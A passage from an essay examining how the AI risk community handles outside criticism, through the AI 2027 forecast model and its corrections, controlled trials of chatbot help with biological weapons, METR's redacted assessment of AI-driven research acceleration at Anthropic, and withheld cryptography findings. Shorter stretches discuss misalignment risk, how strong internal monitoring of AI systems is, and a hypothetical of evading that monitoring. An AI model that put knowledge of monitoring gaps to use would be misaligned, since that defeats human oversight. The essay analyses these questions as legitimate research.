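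Critical posts can also do well on the forums. Ben Garfinkel, who led a research institute on AI governance, wrote an EA Forum post questioning deference to Yudkowsky's estimates of doom. Longterm Wiki, a catalogue of AI safety material, lists the post with a score of 291 and 194 comments. Ahmed's study received three comments on LessWrong. The comparison is rough because the forums differ, and Garfinkel wrote for forum readers while someone else posted Ahmed's abstract. Still, it is consistent with a community that eagerly debates its own dissenters but pays little attention to outside critics.

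Dissenters sometimes feel that they have to prove they belong. One EA Forum writer began an attack on the community's accepted views by saying that most of his recent friends were effective altruists, that he had read Yudkowsky's essays and mostly liked them, and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. He expected readers to explain away his argument if they thought he was an outsider. He was guessing at their reaction, but if he was right, those readers trust people for sharing their beliefs, which is how an echo chamber works.

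Some readers of Transformer disputed its criticism. One thought that most of it felt a few years out of date. Another said that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in research grants as part of an effort to involve traditional academics. The same reader added that the *AI 2027* team had worked closely with researchers who regard AI as a normal technology. Roytburg and Miller's data support the point about publication, since 2,874 of the papers in it matched only safety keywords and came from established refereed conferences. Independent experts therefore inspect much technical safety research, but a referee who checks an experiment on deception in a language model need not decide whether such deception could lead to human extinction.

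Experts from other fields also read the official surveys of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) thanks about seventy informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who studies misinformation. The organisers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sent drafts to participants from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society, then aimed for "points of broad consensus". This procedure can correct many data errors and some omissions. It also tends to remove whatever the participants could not agree on, so the public may never see the best objections.

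Some qualified outsiders have decided not to take part in the debate. Metcalf told Hendrix that the futurist vision behind much AI safety work was so wrong that it was "not even worth saying it's wrong", and Burrell did not want to debate on its terms. On the other side, one reader dismissed Transformer's concerns by calling academia "entirely captured and useless". Like members of an echo chamber, all three have a reason to ignore the other side's next argument before hearing it, but three people are too few to show how common this attitude is.

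A survey could test for an echo chamber by asking safety researchers how likely a well-known outside expert would be to reject one of their claims if it were true, and how likely if it were false. It could then ask the outside experts the same questions about safety researchers. Members of an echo chamber would consider the other group equally likely to reject a true claim and a false one. None of the surveys asked these questions.

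## Two AI risk claims criticised in public

The fourth premise of the argument from openness is that authors and readers change their minds when someone shows them an error. A survey can ask safety researchers how far they trust outside experts, but only a real mistake can show how they respond to correction. Two claims about AI have drawn enough public criticism to test the premise. One was a forecast that AI might replace the programmers at AI companies by 2027, and the other was that chatbots help untrained people towards making biological weapons.

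### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, become superhuman in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo was already one of the people whose AI timelines EA Forum users most often deferred to. The group also published a statistical model of when the key step might happen, and its code, so anyone could rerun it with different assumptions.

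That key step was the *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted its arrival by two methods. The simpler one extends a trend that METR had measured in AI systems' *time horizons*. An AI with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025 the longest 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every four and a half months.

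They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. They also had to decide whether the doublings would keep the same pace. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that they would, a 45 per cent chance that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, and a 10 per cent chance that they would slow down. After some adjustments, including one for AI speeding up AI research, both got a median of 2027.

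The second method started from a test of AI research skills and added estimates of the time needed to close several further gaps. A single table gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explained why a system that does well on controlled coding tasks might still be very far from replacing engineers. Readers of the technical appendix could therefore see a serious disagreement from the first day, though the story's title gave only one year.

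### Forty-five months from any starting point

In June 2025 titotal, the forum user who later found the mistake in the expert panel's first report, published a long critique of the model. titotal is a computational physicist and claims no special expertise in AI. The most striking objection requires only the formula for a geometric series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

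4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

The total never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, however large *n* becomes. The model therefore fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. This limit does not depend on how capable AI systems are today or on how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

The table shows how long it would take to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and leaving out the other adjustments.

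| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings keep the same pace | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

No person could do any task in 15 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about four and a half metres. An AI system that starts at that level is sixty billion times further behind, but under the faster rule it arrives only eight months later. A Reddit user had already run the published code with this starting point, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulations used a constant doubling time.

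The 45 months follow correctly from the assumptions. The objection showed that the faster half of the forecast depended largely on two guesses, the current doubling time and how fast it would shrink. The second had very little evidence behind it, but the original model included no uncertainty about it. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months, in autumn 2032. At 15 per cent it would be 30 months, in autumn 2027.

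*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a long reply published in December 2025, argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under this rule, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This answers the nanosecond test well, but it does not support the figure of 10 per cent.

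### Why earlier readers missed it

The AI Futures Project said that hundreds of people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication. Most probably read the story but not the code. The group sent the whole website to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said he had read only a little of it in draft. If each reader of the code had a 5 per cent chance of finding a fault, as assumed earlier, ten readers would together have only a 40 per cent chance of finding it.

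Even people who opened the code could miss the problem. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but had not realised how oddly it behaved. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that a reader called Peter Johnson had pointed out problems with the model before titotal did. Johnson wrote no long post about them, so few people heard of his work.

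titotal had at first intended to ignore *AI 2027*, and looked into it only when it kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the episode proved that people who warn of AI doom should submit their work to traditional peer review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, replied that peer review was exactly what had just happened. He was right about its quality, since few journal referees would rewrite the authors' equations, redraw their graphs and publish the code. But Cowen's complaint has some force because of the timing. A referee reads a paper before the public does, and this review came after the story had already found its audience. A forecast that never becomes famous might not get such a review at all.

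Forum readers did not dismiss titotal as an outsider. The critique's title called the model "bad", which thezvi thought unfair, but the critique soon had a score of 273 on LessWrong, more than any of his own posts there had received. titotal had shown the authors a draft, and Lifland checked it for factual errors. Members of an echo chamber could easily have used the critique's tone as an excuse to ignore it.

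### What the authors accepted and what they refused

The AI Futures Project had already offered to pay for corrections, and it gave titotal and Johnson $500 each. The worst mistake titotal's work exposed was in how the model calculated AI's speedup of research. The authors thought that AI was making research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. They had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

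titotal found the symptom by running the model backwards. For the years before 2025, it implied that AI had made researchers slower than they would have been with no AI at all. The authors traced this to the formula and found that correcting it moved their median nine months later. The mistake was a slip, and it had survived because nobody had compared the model with the past.

They also withdrew an argument that progress was accelerating, which they had based on companies releasing new models sooner after finishing them. These shorter delays are actually a reason to think that the recent trend overstated the pace of progress. Suppose a company finishes two models 24 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one. The releases are then only 18 months apart, so progress looks a third faster than it was.

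The authors also conceded that their model had not produced a graph that Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander had shared online as the group's prediction. They apologised, and later found a separate bug in the code that drew the graph. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer to the forecast, saying that it relied substantially on intuition. titotal retracted a mistaken accusation that the authors had left a key estimate out of their document.

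The authors still defended the accelerating curve. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon, because it could finish anything a person could, however long the person took. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a hundred-year project has little left to learn before it can manage a two-hundred-year one.

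The first argument shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but not that it was already bending in 2025, or by how much. Lifland guessed from his experience as a programmer that the effect would become substantial only for tasks that take weeks or months, and he admitted that the formula was too aggressive for short ones. On the podcast he nevertheless gave a 90 per cent chance of accelerating doublings, twice his original figure. He added that his belief in an eventual acceleration did not depend much on past data. If so, critics who pointed out that the curve fitted past data badly were unlikely to change his mind about the acceleration.

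Some later evidence supports him. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that progress on easy-to-check software tasks had already entered the accelerating phase, because an AI that can find and fix its own mistakes can keep working for as long as it needs. But much of AI research is hard to check, and the post also notes that AI systems often show poor judgement on other kinds of task.

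titotal and the authors also disagreed about whether anybody should use such a model. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never, and concluded that people should not base decisions about their lives on any of them. The authors liked the six curves but rejected the conclusion. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about the future, they said, and a rough model is better than an unstated guess. No further data about time horizons would settle this, because it is a question about what to do when the evidence is poor.

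### Criticism, events and the moving forecast

The AI Futures Project kept a record that makes it possible to tell, at least roughly, whether forecasters changed their minds because somebody corrected them or because events surprised them. The table gives the dates by which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

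| When they forecast | Lifland's median | Lifland's stated reason | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | The original model gave early dates | 2028 |
| July–August 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model | 2030 |

"Downlift" seems to refer to a trial METR published that July, in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 therefore had at least two causes, criticism and events. Kokotajlo's change was due to events, since he said in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the story.

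The effect of criticism is clearer in the model's results than in its authors' opinions. In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland moved his median under the simpler method from 2027 to 2029 in response to earlier feedback. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, all the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson, together with a few small ones by the authors themselves, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. Correcting the mistake that titotal exposed accounted for nine of those 27 months. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

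Lifland thought from the start that his model probably left things out, so his own forecast already allowed for part of the correction the critics later made. His personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the more complex method gave December 2028.

In December AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. The new model broke down the five-year figure roughly as follows.

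| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend | 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year later |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of a year came directly from AI systems having improved more slowly than the old model predicted. The mistake titotal exposed can explain at most one of the two years in the second row. Much of the rest came from omissions the authors found when they rebuilt the model. For example, they had assumed that new ideas would never become harder to find, and they had left out the computing power researchers need to test ideas. These omissions may have mattered more than anything titotal or Johnson found. The authors might never have looked for them if nobody had criticised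 the old model, but their account does not establish that.

Newspapers covered this badly. In January 2026 *The Guardian* and others reported that a leading expert had delayed his date for the destruction of humanity. They compared the year that the authors had once considered most likely with the new model's median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the most likely year even if nobody has changed their mind. The AI 2027 story had added to the confusion. In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a team member recalled that by publication it was too late to rewrite the story for a later year.

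AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were that new AI systems had continued the fast trend and METR had improved its measurements. Both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by the new Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the horizon needed for full automation from three years to one.

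In August the group made a change that looks more like a late response to criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since people disagreed strongly about how fast the curve accelerates and nobody knew what horizon was enough. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast with AI as without it, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

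This calculation is much easier to follow than the one titotal criticised, and a reader can see at once which number to doubt. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for the current speed-up. With that value and the same doubling time, the calculation gives spring 2030. The authors were encouraged that the new method, the old one and a third based on company revenue gave similar dates. But the same three people chose the inputs for every method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

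### Did the corrections bring the forecast closer to the truth?

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecast dates earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They meant a system that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers, which is a harder standard than the original model's superhuman coder. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic.

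Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model had put the chance of an acceleration as large as this estimate by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. The biggest change in the December 2025 rebuild had been to reduce how much the model assumed AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. If METR is right, that change was in the wrong direction, or at least too large. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the discrepancy but reached no firm conclusion.

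Correcting the formula was reasonable, even though fixing one of two errors that cancel makes a model's answer worse until someone fixes the other. If the original code overstated AI's help by nine months and some other assumption understated progress by nine months, the median was right by accident, and titotal's correction would make it nine months too late. Readers should still prefer the corrected version, because they could not have known that the errors would cancel.

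Whether a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027 will be only weak evidence about which version of the model was better. The original gave this about a 55 per cent chance, and the corrected version about 30 per cent. If one arrives by then, the result will favour the original by 55 to 30, or about 1.8 to 1. If none does, it will favour the corrected version by 70 to 45, or about 1.6 to 1. So far, no evidence has settled the question as satellite photographs settled the dispute over the missile gap.

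The critics clearly improved the derivation, but nobody can yet say whether they improved the conclusion. For most of the sixteen months after titotal wrote, events moved the forecasts at least as much as arguments did, and after December 2025 events caused nearly all of the movement. Forecasters should behave this way when new evidence keeps arriving. Because events played so large a part, the authors' return to 2027 does not refute titotal, who said that this model gave little reason to believe in 2027 but never said that 2027 was impossible.

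### Chatbots and biological weapons

Researchers can test much sooner whether a chatbot helps people to do something, by giving it to some people and not to others. The first widely cited evidence on biological weapons did not come from such a test. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., June 2023) describes an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and obtained information that the researchers considered relevant to causing a pandemic. Policy papers soon cited the exercise, some to argue for limits on AI models that anyone can download.

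In November 2023 a LessWrong user called 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, which examined all the citations on biological risk in one of these policy papers. 1a3orn concluded that most of them traced back to a single exercise with no control group. The best remaining evidence was statements by Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see.

The missing control group was a serious omission. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a chatbot find a piece of information. The chatbot has added very little if 55 per cent of people with only a search engine find it too, but a great deal if only 5 per cent do. The exercise at MIT could not distinguish these cases. Noticing this required no knowledge of biology, so a pseudonymous forum user was as well placed as a professor to point it out.

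RAND, which had once classified its bomber studies as Top Secret, ran a trial with the missing comparison and published it. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked small teams to play attackers and write plans over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts then scored how workable the plans were, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

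The main comparison involved only twelve teams, four of which had no language model. With groups that small, the averages would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only written plans, not whether teams could build a weapon. It was still much better evidence than an exercise with no comparison group.

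RAND had already raised the question of whether language models added anything to what was available online in an interim report in October 2023, before 1a3orn's LessWrong post, so the post cannot be credited with RAND's design. Researchers who know how to run trials would also have known about control groups without it. The post may have had more influence on readers who had taken the long list of citations at face value, but nobody measured that.

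OpenAI published a similar trial in January 2024. The 100 participants, half of whom had doctorates in biology, used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 improved the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. Within days, Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's significance test, which adjusted for measuring several outcomes, was too strict and that the results were more worrying than the company suggested. Critics in this debate therefore faulted both the evidence of danger and the evidence of safety as too weak.

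### A trial at the laboratory bench

All these studies measured what people could find out or write down. By 2025 AI systems were doing very well on written tests. Götting and colleagues (2025) found in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. But laboratory work also depends on practical skill, and a novice may not know what to ask or may follow good advice badly.

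Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and those who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

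| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and language models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The percentages in the first row amount to five people and four people, so the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. In the second row, more than two-thirds of novices with AI mastered a laboratory technique, but so did more than half of those without it, and the gap was just short of statistical significance. A study without a control group would have reported only the result for novices with AI, which sounds alarming on its own.

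The models may still have helped. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the whole set that the trial had little power to answer its main question. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time.

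The trial also covers only the models available in mid-2025, which companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. The results took about six months to get from the laboratory to publication and were out of date almost as soon as they appeared. Researchers may need a year to run a better experiment that critics can ask for in an afternoon. Someone who wants to know how much help a novice could get in December 2026 has a good measurement of weaker systems but must guess how much the newer ones would help.

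Criticism and experiment have improved the debate by making the question more precise. People who cited the MIT exercise could simply say that chatbots gave novices dangerous knowledge. After the trials, a careful writer has to say how much a particular model helps, compared with what, and at which stage of the work. It is still unclear whether the original worry will turn out to be justified.

### How far two cases can be trusted

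Both claims were famous, and their authors or successors had published enough for critics to examine. The AI Futures Project was also unusual in offering money for corrections before anyone had written a major critique. Most claims about AI risk attract much less attention, and their errors probably survive more often. Famous cases may therefore make open criticism look more effective than it is, just as well-known intelligence failures can make secret analysis look worse than it is.

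The two cases refute the claim that people who worry about AI never change their work when outsiders criticise it. They cannot show how often this happens, or whether it happens more often than it did among RAND's analysts working under classification, because these cases and the bomber-basing study were all hand-picked. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of the forecasts and risk estimates posted in a given year and pay independent specialists to list the errors in each. They could then count how many of those errors commenters had pointed out and how many the authors had corrected.

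## AI risk evidence that outside critics cannot see

Critics could correct the model behind *AI 2027* because its code was public. Outsiders cannot check an AI company's internal records of how fast its research is going or how often its safety measures fail. The second premise of the argument from openness, that anyone can inspect arguments about AI risk, is weakest where an argument depends on such records, as one of the most influential arguments in the debate did in autumn 2026.

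### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team from METR, which measures AI time horizons, worked inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that the team neither asked nor got to try the unreleased models.

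The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic dated models by when most of its employees could use them, so it could include models it never released. It found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When Anthropic included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

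METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines this measurement with the confidential evidence. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On that guess, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI.

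Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny reports that METR admitted the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

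The private files also showed how close Anthropic was to a threshold in its safety policy, which would treat a twofold speed-up as AI having dramatically accelerated progress. The public version of the company's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version left out how close the estimate was to two, and no outsider could have noticed the omission.

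METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The review may have influenced this conclusion, but Anthropic had also warned investors that same week that it might meet the threshold soon, so it may have reached the conclusion independently.

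### Arguing from a redacted report

Ajeya Cotra, the person EA Forum users most often deferred to on AI timelines, now works at METR. She took no part in the assessment and read only the public version. She drew a surprising conclusion from it in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

1. An AI system's capabilities depend on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She estimated 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which follows if algorithms used to account for between half and two-thirds of progress.
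2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, then making algorithms improve three times as fast takes 3², or nine, times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she put this at 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. Her final guess was about 10 times.

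Anthropic's staff had informally reported a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra took as support. She wrote that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Anyone can check these steps without seeing the redacted evidence. The steps turn a modest uncertainty about the starting figure into a very large one. The table shows this for the first two steps, assuming that algorithms used to account for half of progress.

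| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The public text also lets readers catch an error in Cotra's summary. She wrote that progress had doubled compared with the previous twelve months, when the text compared it with the nineteen months from March 2024. But neither she nor her readers could check the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic had redacted the reasons for it.

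In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the result unsurprising because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He listed the absence of any observed bottleneck as a central conclusion, then noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also thought METR was hinting that it had a stronger case than the one it could make public. This may be true, but METR described much of the redacted evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations", so that evidence may be more ambiguous than what was published.

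Mowshowitz conceded that someone who looks only at released models can argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The case that it has changed depends on unreleased models, which outsiders cannot access. The part of the assessment that the public can most easily repeat therefore supports its conclusion least.

The AI Futures Project also shortened its timelines that month, mainly because of METR's estimate, and two of its forecasters had commented on Cotra's post. Much of the agreement among these writers therefore comes from one study, and if the redacted evidence misled METR's small team, it also misled the writers.

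### Examples that changed the reviewers' judgement

In October METR had published a review of another part of the same August risk report, on *misalignment*, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version, and they called the review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They based this mainly on its models not being capable enough to cause one, and less on its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

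Anthropic monitors what its AI systems do inside the company. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Someone who reasoned correctly from all 186 public pages would still have been too reassured.

This kind of bias can arise even if a company withholds evidence for good reasons. Suppose it tries to evade its own monitoring in 20 ways and succeeds with five. It publishes the 15 failures but only one success, because the other four would teach an attacker what to do. Readers then see one success in 16 attempts, or about 6 per cent, when the true figure is 25 per cent. They could correct for this if they knew how many attempts were withheld and why.

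Readers can still examine the argument itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight main claims, including one that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A philosopher or an engineer can ask whether the conclusion would follow if all eight were true, and whether the report omits some route to disaster. They can also judge METR's reasons for accepting a conclusion even though it found the supporting evidence inadequate. But they cannot check how strong the monitoring is.

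Outsiders can sometimes notice that evidence is missing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain in productivity but had published almost nothing about the survey behind it or what the figure meant. Reviewers with access can also check the evidence itself. In May, METR (2026) examined an earlier risk report that relied on another survey of Anthropic's staff, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. The error was small, but METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to provide much evidence about risk.

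### Published and restricted findings in cryptography

Anthropic published some of its models' discoveries that autumn and withheld others. On 30 November it released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, including a fast quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind such codes. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so anyone can confirm they contain no errors.

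Checking the proofs by computer cannot settle whether the new attack endangers real systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two American standards built on lattices, though it expected the attack to improve. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in both standards. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, agreed that there was no immediate threat but warned against dismissing the breakthrough. Other cryptographers can read the papers and dispute any of these judgments.

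The companies handled a second group of findings very differently. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they named no affected algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

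Outsiders had to interpret official statements instead. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The statements could both be true, since a serious threat may not be immediate, but The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. *The New York Times* also reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, an arrangement that would come very close to classified analysis.

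The case for restricting these findings is strong. If the companies published a working attack on a code in everyday use, criminals and foreign intelligence services could exploit it before banks and hospitals replaced the code. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, do not expect to finish replacing their own systems until the first half of 2027.

Companies also withhold evidence to avoid helping their competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) distinguishes information that malicious actors could use from information that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. People who fear an AI catastrophe might also accept withholding commercially sensitive information, since a rival that learns how to improve its models faster brings the danger closer. But withholding it also protects the company's profits, and an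 outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed to a redaction.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' announcement supports the second point, because two laboratories had found weaknesses separately. If ten other groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding one within a year, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she saw the findings as a reason for more adaptable defences, not as evidence that current encryption was failing.

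Goldwasser's argument is compatible with keeping the details secret for a while. Once people have replaced a weak code, the companies can publish the attack fairly safely, and other cryptographers can then judge whether the warning was justified. Anthropic has no comparable moment at which it could safely publish its research data, though the data will become less valuable as competitors catch up.

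### Deep-access reviewers and cleared advisers

Cold War governments also let selected outsiders see secret evidence. The scientists who advised American presidents on missile defence often kept their university posts, much as METR's staff remain employees of METR. However, the two arrangements differ in ways that affect how much the public should trust them.

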